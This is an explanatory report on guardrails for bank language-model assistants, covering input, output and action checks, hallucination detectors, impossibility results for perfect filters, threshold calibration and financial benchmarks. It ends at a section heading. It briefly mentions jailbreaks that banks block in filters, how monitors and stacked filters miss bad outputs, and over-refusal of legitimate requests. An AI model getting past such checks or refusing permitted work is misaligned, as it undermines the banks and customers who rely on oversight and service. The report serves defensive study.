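# Continuous guardrails on language models in consumer finance: limiting bias, false answers and harmful actions

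## How a bank's language-model assistant is checked

Banks, lenders and financial apps use large language models to answer customers, help staff with loan files and, in some places, move money. A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word. It writes an answer by repeating this prediction. This process does not check the answer against the customer's contract, so banks use other programs, and people, to do that. These checks are called guardrails.

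Much of the work is ordinary customer service. *Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions* (2026) describes models that explain why a payment is pending, help fill in forms, and turn a complicated fee schedule into an example with the customer's own figures. Some assistants serve staff instead. PYMNTS's *Bank of America Equips Customer Service Reps With Gen AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the bank added generative AI to EricaAssist, which works alongside its service representatives. In lending, models can pull figures out of bank statements and tax forms. *Leveraging Large Language Models in Finance*, by Bagattini, Brière and colleagues, records this use from a June 2024 workshop of finance and technology experts. Only 3 of 20 respondents there said their organisations already used such models in dealing with the public.

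A few assistants now take actions as well as answer questions. *Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes one at Ryt Bank, a licensed digital bank in Malaysia, that makes transfers once the customer has confirmed them. Four large US banks are more cautious about agents built by other companies, and let them see a customer's account but not move money on their own, according to *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (PYMNTS, October 2026).

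### Three harms

Unequal treatment occurs when customers who are alike in every relevant way get different answers, terms or decisions because of race, sex, age or a proxy for these, such as a name or postcode. A model can learn such patterns from training data that reflect past discrimination or contain too little about some groups. Bagattini and colleagues point out that the model can then amplify these patterns and apply them systematically to everyone it serves.

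A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or that the sources given to the model do not support. A statement can meet just one of these conditions. For example, a model might repeat a fee from last year's schedule, which is supported but now false, or give the right fee from its training with no document to support it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes hallucinations to training and testing that reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty, much as some school exams do.

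A harmful action is any change the assistant makes outside the conversation that hurts someone, such as paying the wrong person, closing an account or sending personal data to a stranger. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) distinguishes checks on content from checks at the point where a proposed action takes effect in another system, and argues that a firm needs both. A bank may never recover a mistaken payment, while it can correct a wrong sentence in the next message.

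### Guardrails and training

A guardrail is a check outside the model's text generation that can pass, change, block or escalate an input, an answer or an action. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025) also applies the word to staff courses, committees and disclaimers.

In training, people rank or grade sample responses, and developers adjust the model itself to make the preferred kind more likely. The examples can cover only a small fraction of what customers will ask, and *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) identifies refusals of legitimate requests as a persistent side effect. Zöller, Iurshina and Röder, whose company supplies a system to about 9,000 employees of the German bank LBBW, also argue in *Trustworthy Generative AI for Financial Services* against relying on the model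 provider's training, because a bank cannot adapt it to a particular use and malicious users can get around it. Engineers can update a separate filter without retraining the model, as She, Peterson and colleagues note in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025). *NeMo Guardrails* (2023), which introduced an early toolkit for building such filters, presented them as a supplement to training.

Guardrails are not fully separate from training, because many of them are themselves trained language models. When someone reports a new jailbreak (a message written to get a model past its rules), Ryt Bank's engineers block it within hours by editing the filter's instructions, and later train the filter on it. The filter counts as a guardrail because it sits outside the model that writes the answer.

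### One question about a mortgage

Suppose a US customer types, "What will it cost me to pay off my mortgage early?" Some lenders charge a prepayment penalty for this, but not all mortgages carry one, according to *What is a prepayment penalty?*, a help page from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator. Nolo's *When Are Prepayment Penalties Allowed in New Mortgages?* explains that federal law allows the fee on new mortgages only in the first three years, and caps it at 2% of the balance in the first two years and 1% in the third. If this customer owes $200,000, the fee can be at most $4,000 in the second year and $2,000 in the third.

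The message first goes through an input check. In NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, the documentation of a widely known toolkit, this check screens for jailbreaks, unwanted topics and personal data. At Ryt Bank, a language model sorts each message into categories of violation and labels it safe or unsafe. The check may miss a disguised attempt to extract another customer's details, or it may block an innocent customer who pasted in a loan statement full of account numbers. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that the British bank NatWest built to sort reports of fraud, scams and disputed payments. The assistant's input filter blocks every message that isn't in English. A mortgage service with the same rule would reject a harmless question in Polish, and the rule would affect some groups of customers far more than others.

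Next the system looks for the bank's current policy. It uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means fetching relevant documents first and having the model answer from them. Chua and colleagues describe how this works at Ryt Bank. A model rewrites the question, using the earlier conversation to fill gaps so that it makes sense on its own. Another program turns the rewritten question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and searches bank documents for passages with similar numbers. A scoring model reorders the results, and the best passages go to the language model along with the question.

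Similarity in meaning is not a reliable way to tell which rule applies, because a superseded fee schedule reads almost exactly like its replacement, and so does the policy for another product or country. In Canada, for example, the charge is usually the higher of three months' interest and a figure called the interest rate differential, according to the Government of Canada's *Mortgage fees*. At a 6% rate, three months' interest on this customer's balance is $3,000, which is plausible but wrong. A sound source can also mislead. The CFPB page mentions penalty periods of "three or five years", which can describe older contracts but exceeds the limit for new US loans. A retrieval guardrail can discard passages by date, product and jurisdiction if someone has labelled the documents correctly.

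The model then drafts an answer. The customer never said which loan they meant or when it began, so it may be better for the model to ask. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested models on questions that lacked such a detail. When the models answered anyway, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, and they stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context in only 27 of 471 attempts. Across the study, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedging words, so readers often can't tell from the tone that an answer may be wrong.

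An output check examines the draft before the customer sees it. The Association of Banks in Singapore describes scoring models, fixed rules that search for particular phrases, and a second language model that applies written criteria. It also recommends a relevancy check, which compares each part of the answer with the source text and flags any part that does not match. The system can then refuse to answer, generate a new answer or add a qualification. Experiments have to establish how well such checks find false answers, but the mortgage case shows one weakness. A check that measures similarity may pass "The fee is 2% in the third year" because it closely resembles a source that allows 2% in the first two years. Zöller and colleagues treat a similar source passage as assurance that part of an answer is correct, but similarity is not enough when the meaning of a sentence depends on one number.

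The retrieved documents can also change a check's verdict. She et al. gave five filters the same responses with and without harmless retrieved text beside the user's question, and their verdict changed in 8.4% of cases on average. People labelled 150 of the changed verdicts, and 64% had gone from right to wrong. Those filters looked for dangerous content, so the rate does not apply to checks on answers about mortgage fees.

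If the customer now writes "Fine, pay it off", an action check takes over. Ryt Bank's payment system, for example, extracts five fields from the request, including the recipient, account number and amount, and tests them against banking rules. The bank's back-end systems then check the balance and transaction limits and look for signs of money laundering. Finally, the customer must choose Approve, Decline or Edit, and give a second proof of identity for larger sums. Chua and colleagues argue that these checks keep false statements in payment conversations from affecting execution. Their argument is persuasive for a mistyped recipient but less so for the mortgage, where every field could be correct and the customer could still approve a payoff because an earlier message had given the wrong fee.

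The system also keeps a log. To reconstruct an error, an investigator would need the question, the retrieved passages, the versions of the model and the policy, the draft and each verdict. A log of blocked messages alone, such as the database of violations that Zöller and colleagues describe, omits the bad answers that the filter passed. Privacy is a reason to keep less. Ryt Bank discards prompts, extracted fields and decisions when a session ends, although it evidently keeps some record, because it reports hallucinations in fewer than 1.5% of cases in its production logs.

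That figure may understate the rate of false answers to general questions. Most of the false answers came from the part of the assistant that handles these questions, where the bank tolerates up to 2%. If general questions accounted for a quarter of all cases and nearly all of the errors, the rate among them could approach 6%. The paper does not give the actual shares.

Experts then review some of the conversations. The Association of Banks in Singapore advises banks to review more as risk rises, from occasional samples for an assistant that directs people to forms to every output when money is at stake. Samples can miss rare errors. If 20 customers received the wrong fee and a reviewer reads one conversation in a hundred at random, there is about an 82% chance that the reviewer sees none of the 20. NatWest's specialists tested its assistant in three rounds, giving yes-or-no ratings and comments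 that developers used to revise it. The bank also tried an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's outputs. The judge agreed with the human raters 79% to 92% of the time on measures such as factual accuracy, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and frustration.

A correction has to address the cause of the error. If the document store still held the old fee schedule, someone must remove it, because instructing the model to "be accurate" would leave it there. Any repair can also break something else, so the bank tests the whole system again whenever the model, the documents or the products change. The guardrails are therefore "continuous" both because of this repeated testing and because they run on every message, answer and action while the service is open.

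Nubank, a large digital bank based in Brazil, routinely does such retesting. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes a card-delivery assistant that went through four live versions on three successive OpenAI models. Before a new version reaches customers, simulated customers talk to it while another program simulates replies from the bank's systems. Engineers compare its results with those of the current version under the same conditions, and only a version that meets a preset criterion goes on to a live trial. The live trials tracked customer satisfaction and the share of people who finished without asking for human help, but a customer who received a confident wrong answer about a fee could still be satisfied and not ask for help.

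### Counting the errors

A guardrail makes two kinds of mistake. A miss is a bad output that it lets through; a false block is a good output that it stops. Take an invented day on which the assistant drafts 1,000 answers, 50 of them bad:

| | Bad answers | Good answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 40 | 20 (false blocks) | 60 |
| Passed | 10 (misses) | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

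Recall, the share of bad answers that the guardrail catches, is 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision, the share of blocked answers that were bad, is 40 of 60, or 67%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 97%, but a guardrail that blocked nothing would reach 95%. Atreya and colleagues report accuracy above 95% for their hallucination filter on a test set of good and bad responses. Without the number of each, a reader cannot work out how many bad responses the filter missed. For handing customers over to a person, they report precision and recall, which are more informative, and both are above 90%.

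Precision also depends on how common bad answers are. Suppose the model improves until only 5 answers in 1,000 are bad, while the guardrail still catches the same share of bad answers and wrongly blocks the same share of good ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it now blocks 4 bad ones and about 21 good ones, so its precision falls to 16%.

Many detectors give a score, and the bank chooses the score at which to block. A lower threshold means fewer misses but more false blocks. Zöller and colleagues tuned their filter to limit false blocks, because frustrated employees might switch to public chatbots with weaker security. AUROC measures a detector across all possible thresholds. It is the chance that a random bad answer gets a more suspect score than a random good one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In *Wrong with Confidence*, using hedging words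 as a sign of error gave an AUROC of only 0.56. In about two thirds of pairs of one bad and one good answer, neither answer contains a hedge, so the two tie.

### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical results establish what any guardrail could guarantee. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a model able to produce any text, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. The proof does not give the error rate of a bank's mortgage answers, but benchmark experiments can estimate it for a fixed set of questions with known answers. To test whether a customer's identity changes the answer, researchers run paired audits, in which they send the same question twice and change only a name or another personal detail.

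Studies of human feedback test whether trainers (people paid to write, rank or grade outputs for training) and financial experts agree with one another, and whether their corrections improve later answers. Attack simulations measure how much planted material it takes to make a model misbehave, and repeated measurements show how quickly test results become outdated. Observation of live services shows what happened to actual customers, but usually without a comparison group. Surveys and official documents record what banks report doing and what regulators require, but don't measure how often the mortgage customer gets the right fee.

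## What mathematics says a guardrail can guarantee

A perfect filter would block every bad answer and pass every good one. Either is easy alone, since a filter can simply block everything or pass everything. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows when a single filter can do both.

The formal model has three parts. The generator is a language model that can produce any finite string of characters, given the right prompt and random choices. The policy is a set of forbidden strings. The guard is any program that reads a prompt and an output, always finishes, and returns "block" or "pass". It may itself be a language model. A perfect guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, which means that some algorithm can correctly determine, in finitely many steps, whether the policy forbids any given string.

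If an algorithm can decide whether the policy forbids any given string, it can serve as the guard. To prove the converse, suppose we have a perfect guard and want to know whether the policy forbids a particular string. The guard takes a prompt as well as an output, so a program tries every prompt and every set of random choices in order until the model produces the string. This search must end because the model can produce every string. The program then gives the prompt and the string to the guard, whose verdict is correct because it is perfect. The search and the guard together are therefore an algorithm that decides the policy, so a perfect guard cannot exist if no such algorithm can.

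Every guard for an undecidable policy is wrong on infinitely many strings. If a guard were wrong on only 40, a programmer could make it perfect by adding a list of those strings with the correct verdicts, but no guard can be perfect for an undecidable policy. A guard that never misses a bad string must therefore block infinitely many good ones.

Some policies are undecidable. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose an assistant writes small programs for a bank's systems to run, and a policy forbids any program that would send money abroad. Any program can be turned into a new one that runs the original with its outputs blocked and then sends money abroad. The new program sends money only if the original stops, so a filter that judged every such program correctly could also tell whether any program stops, which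 Turing proved impossible.

### Bank rules that a program can decide

Whether a quoted rate matches the rate table is decidable if the assistant puts the product, date and rate in fixed fields, because a program can then look up the row and compare two numbers. Free prose is harder to check because the checker must first identify the quoted rate and the product it applies to. If the table is out of date, even a check that works perfectly will pass false rates.

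Whether an answer meets the rule "the advice is not misleading" depends on what the customer understands from it. Amer and colleagues prove that a filter cannot perfectly block harmful messages to an idealised reader with unlimited time and memory who carries out any program a message contains. They add that this is not a theorem about persuasion, so nobody has shown that "misleading" is undecidable for real mortgage customers. A more basic problem for the bank is that the rule doesn't yet define which answers are misleading. Compliance lawyers could replace it with testable conditions, for example that every answer about early repayment must state the penalty and the year it ends. A program may be able to decide whether an answer meets those conditions, but an answer that meets them all could still mislead.

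Actions are easier to guard than text. Amer and colleagues prove a corresponding theorem for a monitor that watches a program run and can stop it. If the policy forbids a list of named actions, such as a transfer to a payee the customer has not confirmed, a perfect monitor exists. It stops the program whenever the next action is on the list. The monitor doesn't have to predict from the text what the program will do, but it must see every action and be able to stop each one.

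Rashie (2026), in *Type-Checked Compliance*, applies this idea to trading rules, such as a cap on any trade at 10% of the day's available capital. An AI system translates the written rule into Lean 4, a programming language that checks mathematical proofs, and a trade goes ahead only if Lean can prove that it obeys the rule. For a single cap, comparing two numbers would be enough. Rashie promises near-certain compliance but names the translation from English into code as the main weakness. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a similar system for assistants that use software tools, limits its guarantee to the formal rule and to trusted inputs. In the trading example, a wrong capital figure could let through a trade that exceeds the cap, even though the proof is valid. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) sensibly proposes exact checks for decidable constraints and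 a mixture of exact and learned checks for free text.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem gives no error rate. Real models stop at a length limit, so the forbidden outputs they can produce form a finite set, and a complete list of them would in principle make a perfect guard. If the policy is undecidable, no algorithm can build the right guard for every length limit, but a particular system could still have a good one. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a computationally efficient filter is not guaranteed to exist.

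The infinitely many errors could also all be strings that no customer will ever receive. Amer and colleagues show that, for any policy and any fixed pattern of use, a guard can catch every bad output while keeping the rate of false blocks below any chosen limit above zero, however small. The guard allows only the outputs on a long enough list of common good ones. A bank does something similar when it lets an assistant send only answers that staff have approved in advance.

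Attackers do not follow a fixed pattern of use. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 comes from an attacker, one attack in ten gets a forbidden output past the guard, and each success costs at least $5,000. The expected loss is then at least 5 cents per conversation, or $50,000 per million conversations, however accurate the guard is on ordinary questions. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that a rule about meaning or effect specify a tolerated error rate, and the pattern of use and adversary to which that rate applies.

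*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a detector can learn to tell if a language model ever produces falsehoods. The detector sees one true statement after another and can check whether the language model would produce any given statement. It succeeds if, from some point on, its answer is always correct. With only true statements to learn from, this is impossible for most collections of possible truths, because a statement that hasn't appeared may be false or may not have come up yet. With examples labelled as false, it becomes possible for every collection the paper considers. The proof allows unlimited examples and time, so it doesn't establish how many examples a bank would need. The result suggests that the answers experts reject contain information that a library of correct policies lacks.

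### "Zero hallucination, by construction"

In *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) describe HALO, a design from the software company FlowX.AI for work such as loan decisions and insurance claims. They accept that any language model can produce unsupported text, and they use "zero hallucination" narrowly, for a system that stops such text from reaching the user unnoticed. Among the limitations, they write that "containment is not elimination" and that some hallucinations will still get through.

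HALO has six layers. The model answers from approved documents, inside a fixed workflow that limits what it can do. Several checks then score the answer, and the system withholds it if the score is too low. The system also logs every step and monitors for drops in quality over time. Some checks are exact. If an invoice total is €1,234.56 and the model reports €1,243.56, a search of the invoice will not find the reported figure, and the line items will not add up to it.

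The theorem allows a system like this, but where the policy is undecidable, it rules out the stronger reading of the title unless the system also rejects good answers. "By construction" would fairly describe an assistant that copies a fee directly from a table and never lets the model write the number. HALO checks free text with weighted scores and an LLM judge, which estimate whether an answer is supported. Răduță and colleagues still conclude that in HALO "a hallucination cannot reach the user unseen, unflagged, or uncorrected", but this conflicts with the limitations they list.

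Their experiment shows the size of the gap. They rebuilt two of HALO's checks and ran them on 2,700 human-annotated responses, about 35% of which contained at least one unsupported passage. Matching against the source had an AUROC of 0.640, an LLM judge had 0.846, and averaging the two did slightly worse than the judge alone. After they discarded the half of the responses with the lowest matching scores, 24% of the rest still contained a hallucination.

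On text written from structured records, matching had almost the same precision as blocking every response would have had. It caught 95.2% of bad responses with a precision of 65.4%, and Răduță and colleagues call it a strong detector for such text. But their figures imply that about 64% of the responses were bad and that matching flagged about 94% of all responses. The experiment left out HALO's other layers, so it does not give the error rate of the whole system.

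### When bad answers are rare

A filter's precision falls as bad answers become rarer, so most of the answers it blocks can be good. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000,000 answers, of which 1% are bad, and a filter catches 90% of the bad answers and wrongly blocks 5% of the good ones. It catches 9,000 of the 10,000 bad answers and misses 1,000. It also blocks 49,500 of the 990,000 good answers. Of the 58,500 answers it blocks, only 9,000, or about 15%, are bad.

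The filter is still useful because it reduces the share of bad answers reaching customers from one in 100 to about one in 940. But it also blocks many answers, and reviewing them at two minutes each would take a person 1,950 hours. For half of the blocked answers to be bad, the filter would have to block only about 0.9% of good answers, down from 5%.

A test set can hide this problem, because researchers often include far more bad cases than a bank would meet. The same filter gives very different results as the mix changes:

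| Share of answers that are bad | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 8% | 61% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

For this reason, *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models predict unethical behaviour, reports precision on the assumption that 8% of messages are malicious, which is its estimate for real use. A bank needs its own figure, which it can get only by having people check a random sample of answers, including those the filter passed.

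### Filters that fail on the same cases

A second filter could catch some of the 1,000 misses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual argument that if two filters fail independently, the chance that both miss a case is the product of their separate chances. Two filters that each miss 10% would then together miss 1%, or 100 of the 10,000 bad answers. If they always fail on the same cases, all 1,000 still get through.

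Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured where real filters fall between these extremes. The test used 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, 560 of which a filter should have blocked. Two LLM judges each missed 10.5% of those 560. If they had failed independently, 1.1% would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did. Each judge caught only about half of what the other missed. At that rate, a second judge would cut the bank's 1,000 misses to roughly 490.

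Yang got a better result by pairing one of the judges with a different kind of filter, a list of 174 text patterns that missed 13.4% on its own. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent. Yang found no sign that the two tended to fail together, but could not establish that they were independent. On a set of cloud-computing actions it was not written for, the list missed 52.9%. The tests covered computer operations rather than answers to bank customers, and nobody was adapting attacks to beat the filters.

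Using a second judge from another company did not clearly help, and *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) likewise reports that models from different providers make correlated errors. A filter's accuracy alone also did not predict how much it would add when combined with others. When Yang added rules to the pattern list, it caught more cases by itself, but at least one judge in any group of three had already caught each of those additional cases.

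The miss rate depends on how we count cases sent to a person. One judge missed 1.4% of the bad actions if these cases counted as catches, and 9.8% if they did not. The lower figure is fair only if a person actually reviews each case and decides correctly.

These results weaken HALO's central calculation. Răduță and colleagues describe the share of hallucinations that escape as at most the product of the layers' miss rates. When filters tend to fail together, the true share is higher than that product. HALO's exact matching may reduce this problem because it works differently from the judge, but the experiment's reported results do not include how often both missed the same response.

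A second filter also adds false blocks. If either filter can stop an answer, and each independently blocks 5% of good ones, together they block 9.75%, or about 96,500 of the 990,000 good answers. Compared with filters that tend to make the same mistakes, independent filters miss fewer bad answers but block more good ones.

### Setting a threshold from labelled cases

Statistics can turn a tolerated error rate into a threshold. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, describe a monitor that scores an answer for safety as the model writes it, and raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. To limit misses, the bank collects answers that experts have labelled as bad and counts how many each possible threshold would let through. It then picks the lowest threshold for which

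(misses + 1) ÷ (labelled bad answers + 1) ≤ the tolerated miss rate.

With 199 bad answers and a tolerated rate of 5%, the threshold may let through at most nine. The calculation adds 1 to the 199 to count the next bad answer, which nobody has seen yet. If that answer comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to fall at any place when all 200 are ranked by score. It can get through only if it ranks among the ten that look safest, which has a chance of 10 in 200, or 5%.

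This bound holds on average. If many banks each collected 199 cases and set a threshold, their average miss rate would be at most 5%, but an unlucky bank's could be higher. Schirmer and colleagues also give a stricter version that keeps the miss rate within the limit with a chosen level of confidence. At 95% confidence, the standard calculation for such counts would allow four misses among the 199 instead of nine.

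The rarer the errors, the more answers experts must label. Even the simpler method needs at least 99 bad answers to guarantee a miss rate of at most 1%. If 1% of answers are bad, experts would have to read about 9,900 answers to find that many.

The guarantee limits only how many bad answers get through. If the score barely separates good answers from bad, the threshold can meet the guarantee only by blocking many good answers. In one of their tests, on mathematics problems, Schirmer and colleagues allowed about 30% false alarms. A separate checking model then caught more than 90% of wrong solutions, while the writing model's own word probabilities caught only about half.

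The calculation assumes that experts labelled the cases correctly, that nobody changed the scoring model afterwards, and that past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. Bad answers that engineers invented for a test may violate the last assumption, because real ones can look quite different.

An average can also hide a high error rate in one group. Suppose a monitor misses 4% of bad answers about ordinary mortgages and 24% of those about reverse mortgages. If ordinary mortgages account for 95% of bad answers and reverse mortgages for the rest, the monitor misses exactly 5% overall. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set a limit on errors among the questions that a model chose to answer. When they changed the mix of topics and difficulty, the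 standard method exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. Using a separate threshold for each group eliminated the violations in their two main tests, but the share of questions the models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. A small group may also have too few labelled cases to support its own threshold.

### Changing questions and late labels

If the inputs change, the guarantee weakens by a known amount. For false alarms, *ConformalGuard* (2026) measures the change as the largest difference between the old and new probabilities of any event, and adds this to the original limit. With a limit of 5% and a change of 10 percentage points, the guaranteed limit rises to 15%. Monitoring can warn of a change, but the bank needs new labels and a new threshold to restore the guarantee. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) suggests recalibrating when the measured change approaches the point at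 which the old threshold would exceed its limit.

Some harmful changes leave the inputs unchanged. If a bank raises its prepayment penalty on 1 January, customers will ask the same questions on 2 January, but the right answer will be different. No test of the questions alone can detect this. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, simulated such a change in a set of about 590,000 card transactions, and monitoring without labels failed to detect it. Solozobov calls the wait for labels a "blind period"; in card fraud it lasts days or weeks, until customers report charges they did not make.

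Online methods avoid the assumption that past and future are alike by adjusting the threshold as results arrive. An error makes the system more cautious, and a good result relaxes it slightly. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, study this method for systems that return a set of possible answers and widen the set to be more cautious. For any sequence of questions, the average error rate after T rounds differs from the target by at most

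B/(ηT) + (d + 1)/T,

where B is the largest possible score, η is the size of each adjustment and d is the longest delay in rounds. Take B = 1, η = 0.05 and a delay of up to 500 rounds. After 10,000 rounds the bound is 5.2 percentage points, so a system with a target of 5% could still have averaged 10.2%. After a million rounds the gap is at most 0.05 points. But this is a long-run average, and it permits a very bad month if enough good ones surround it.

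The bound also requires every result to arrive eventually. If staff can follow up only a limited number of cases at once, Wang and Simeone's method picks cases at random and weights their results more heavily to make up for the missing ones. The average still approaches the target, but more slowly. Delay can also make the system overcorrect, because it handles many more questions before the effect of the last adjustment appears. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) notes this risk and addresses it in tests on complaints to the CFPB, where the labels for one day's complaints arrive on different days.

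*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), on monitoring RAG systems, proves that late labels slow the detection of a problem but leave its guarantee valid, as long as the delay does not depend on the outcome. A bank that relies on complaints for labels cannot assume this, because a customer who notices a wrong fee may complain within days, while one who never notices produces no label.

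## Benchmark tests of methods against wrong answers

Each question in a benchmark comes with a known answer, so researchers can count every wrong answer without relying on customers to notice errors. The best-known financial benchmarks draw their questions from companies' published accounts, and few include questions a customer would ask about a mortgage.

### How often current models are right

The newest models solve most self-contained financial problems. *RiskReason* (Yousefi, Gharegozlou and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 205 invented problems about subjects such as loans, collateral and bank capital. Many require the model to update a figure partway through. For example, a bank with $50 million of liquid assets and $45 million of expected outflows has a liquidity ratio of 111%, but if a downgrade disqualifies $8 million of the assets, the ratio falls to 93%. Each model had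 one attempt at each problem and passed only if every required answer was correct. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 90.2% and GPT-6 Astra 88.2%. The three smallest models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), passed between 6% and 29%. Some research on detecting false answers uses models of about this size, so the error rates it reports are probably higher than those of the best current models.

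Some answers were wrong even though the arithmetic was correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro calculated a borrower's chance of default as 13.39%, rising to 23.62% under stress. The problem set a 15% limit on the stressed figure, but the model applied it to the unstressed one and reported no breach. A guardrail that checked only the calculations would have passed this answer.

Models do less well on longer tasks. Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) tests them on building financial spreadsheets, and in October 2026 the leader, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 76.67%. Customer service at a bank is even harder. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) simulates a bank with 698 policy and product documents and 97 customer requests. In one request, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the assistant to freeze a card, but the card's rules and recent transactions require the assistant to cancel it. The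 assistant succeeds only if the bank's database ends up in the correct state, which takes an average of 18.6 documents and 9.5 actions per request.

GPT-5.2 had the best result in March 2026, at 25.5%. Finding the documents was only part of the difficulty, because the best score was still 39.7% when Shi and colleagues gave the models exactly the documents they needed. The models were also inconsistent, and none had more than a 13.4% chance of completing a request correctly four times in a row. Scores have since risen, and Qwen3.8 Max leads Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking* results with 51.3%. Even the top model therefore fails about half the requests, although a failed request does not always mean that the assistant told the customer something false.

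### Answering only from retrieved text

The most common way to reduce false answers is to restrict the model to retrieved documents. The system numbers the passages it finds and instructs the model to use only those passages, cite the number of each one it relies on, and answer "I don't know" if none is relevant. This method works only if the search finds the right passages.

Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, measured how much accuracy depends on retrieving the right passages. The test has 2,967 questions about 495 annual reports, such as what a company's total revenue was. A program cut each report into overlapping passages of 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and picked the five closest in meaning to the question. All twenty models received the same five passages. When these contained the necessary information, the models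 were right 77.9% of the time on average. On the 575 questions where they did not, accuracy fell to 12.0%. Spörer concludes that better retrieval offers more room for improvement than a better model.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest accuracy, 88.4%, compared with 82.8% for human annotators who had no time pressure. The comparison favours the model because its score leaves out questions where retrieval failed, while the human score covers the whole task. Claude models answered 12–13% of those questions correctly. Including them lowers Opus 4.6's accuracy to about 74%, below the human figure. Opus 4.6 also graded its own answers and those of most other models.

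A model can have a very low hallucination rate and still be wrong often. Gemini 2.5 Pro hallucinated, meaning it made unsupported statements, in 0.08% of cases, but was 76.6% accurate. Mistral 3 was more accurate, at 81.3%, but hallucinated in 13.0% of cases. Spörer's grading counts a number taken from the wrong row or year of a table as an error but not as a hallucination. An assistant that quoted a real prepayment fee for the wrong mortgage would not be hallucinating by that standard. A bank that sees only a hallucination rate therefore needs to ask which errors the rate excludes.

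The answer key can also be wrong. While updating the benchmark, Spörer corrected 67 incomplete reference answers and 15 that contained unsupported claims. One of the remaining reference answers is debatable. Only 2 of the 20 models matched the key when asked for Unilever's business segments in 2021. The key lists five areas the company had chosen for growth, and the other models tended to confuse these with its three formal reporting segments, which many readers would consider the better answer. Yousefi and colleagues report that no model passed one of their problems and that its reference answer still needs checking.

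### Checking each claim against its source

A cited passage may not support the sentence that cites it. A claim checker tests this by splitting an answer into statements small enough to be true or false on their own. Suppose the mortgage assistant writes, "You are in the third year of your loan, so the fee is 2%, or $4,000." The loan record may support the claim that the loan is in its third year. A fee schedule that allows 1% in that year contradicts the claim that the fee is 2%. The $4,000 is correctly calculated as 2% of $200,000, but it uses the wrong rate.

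*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a checker of this kind for answers to questions about company filings. One model divides the answer into claims and sorts them into six types, including plain numbers, dates, comparisons and calculated figures. Another model finds evidence for each claim. For plain numbers, the system also extracts the value, unit, period and company and looks for an exact match in a table. It then labels each claim supported, contradicted or unverifiable. If a claim is not supported, the system searches again and rewrites that part of the answer, citing a paragraph or table cell.

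Guo and colleagues tested the checker on 1,200 answers by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, in which financial experts had labelled each claim. It caught 90.2% of the false or unsupported claims, and 92.7% of its flags were correct. An established method that looks for disagreement between repeated answers caught 76.5%, and 69.4% of its flags were correct. When a wrong number was within 5% of the true one, the checker caught only 71.4%. Customers might also miss such errors, since someone whose fee is $2,000 might notice if the assistant said $20,000 but would find $2,050 plausible.

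The checker reduced unsupported claims much more than it improved answers. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same retrieved evidence as their own system. On FinQA, a set of questions about company filings, 11.3% of GPT-4o's claims lacked support, compared with 3.6% for the full system, which included the checker. But GPT-4o gave the right final answer 75.8% of the time and the full system 75.1%. When the system deleted bad claims instead of rewriting them, accuracy fell to 70.2%. However, rewriting introduced a new error in 4.1% of the 300 rewritten claims that Guo and colleagues examined.

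Twenty-four financial analysts also used the system for four weeks. Over 1,847 questions, they reported 27 hallucinations that the system had missed, but this count excludes any that the analysts also missed. The trial had no comparison group, and one of the paper's three authors works for a company, Stellaris AI. The analysts reported that they could check a figure in seconds when the citation pointed to a particular table cell, but needed minutes when it pointed to a paragraph.

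### Recomputing numbers in code

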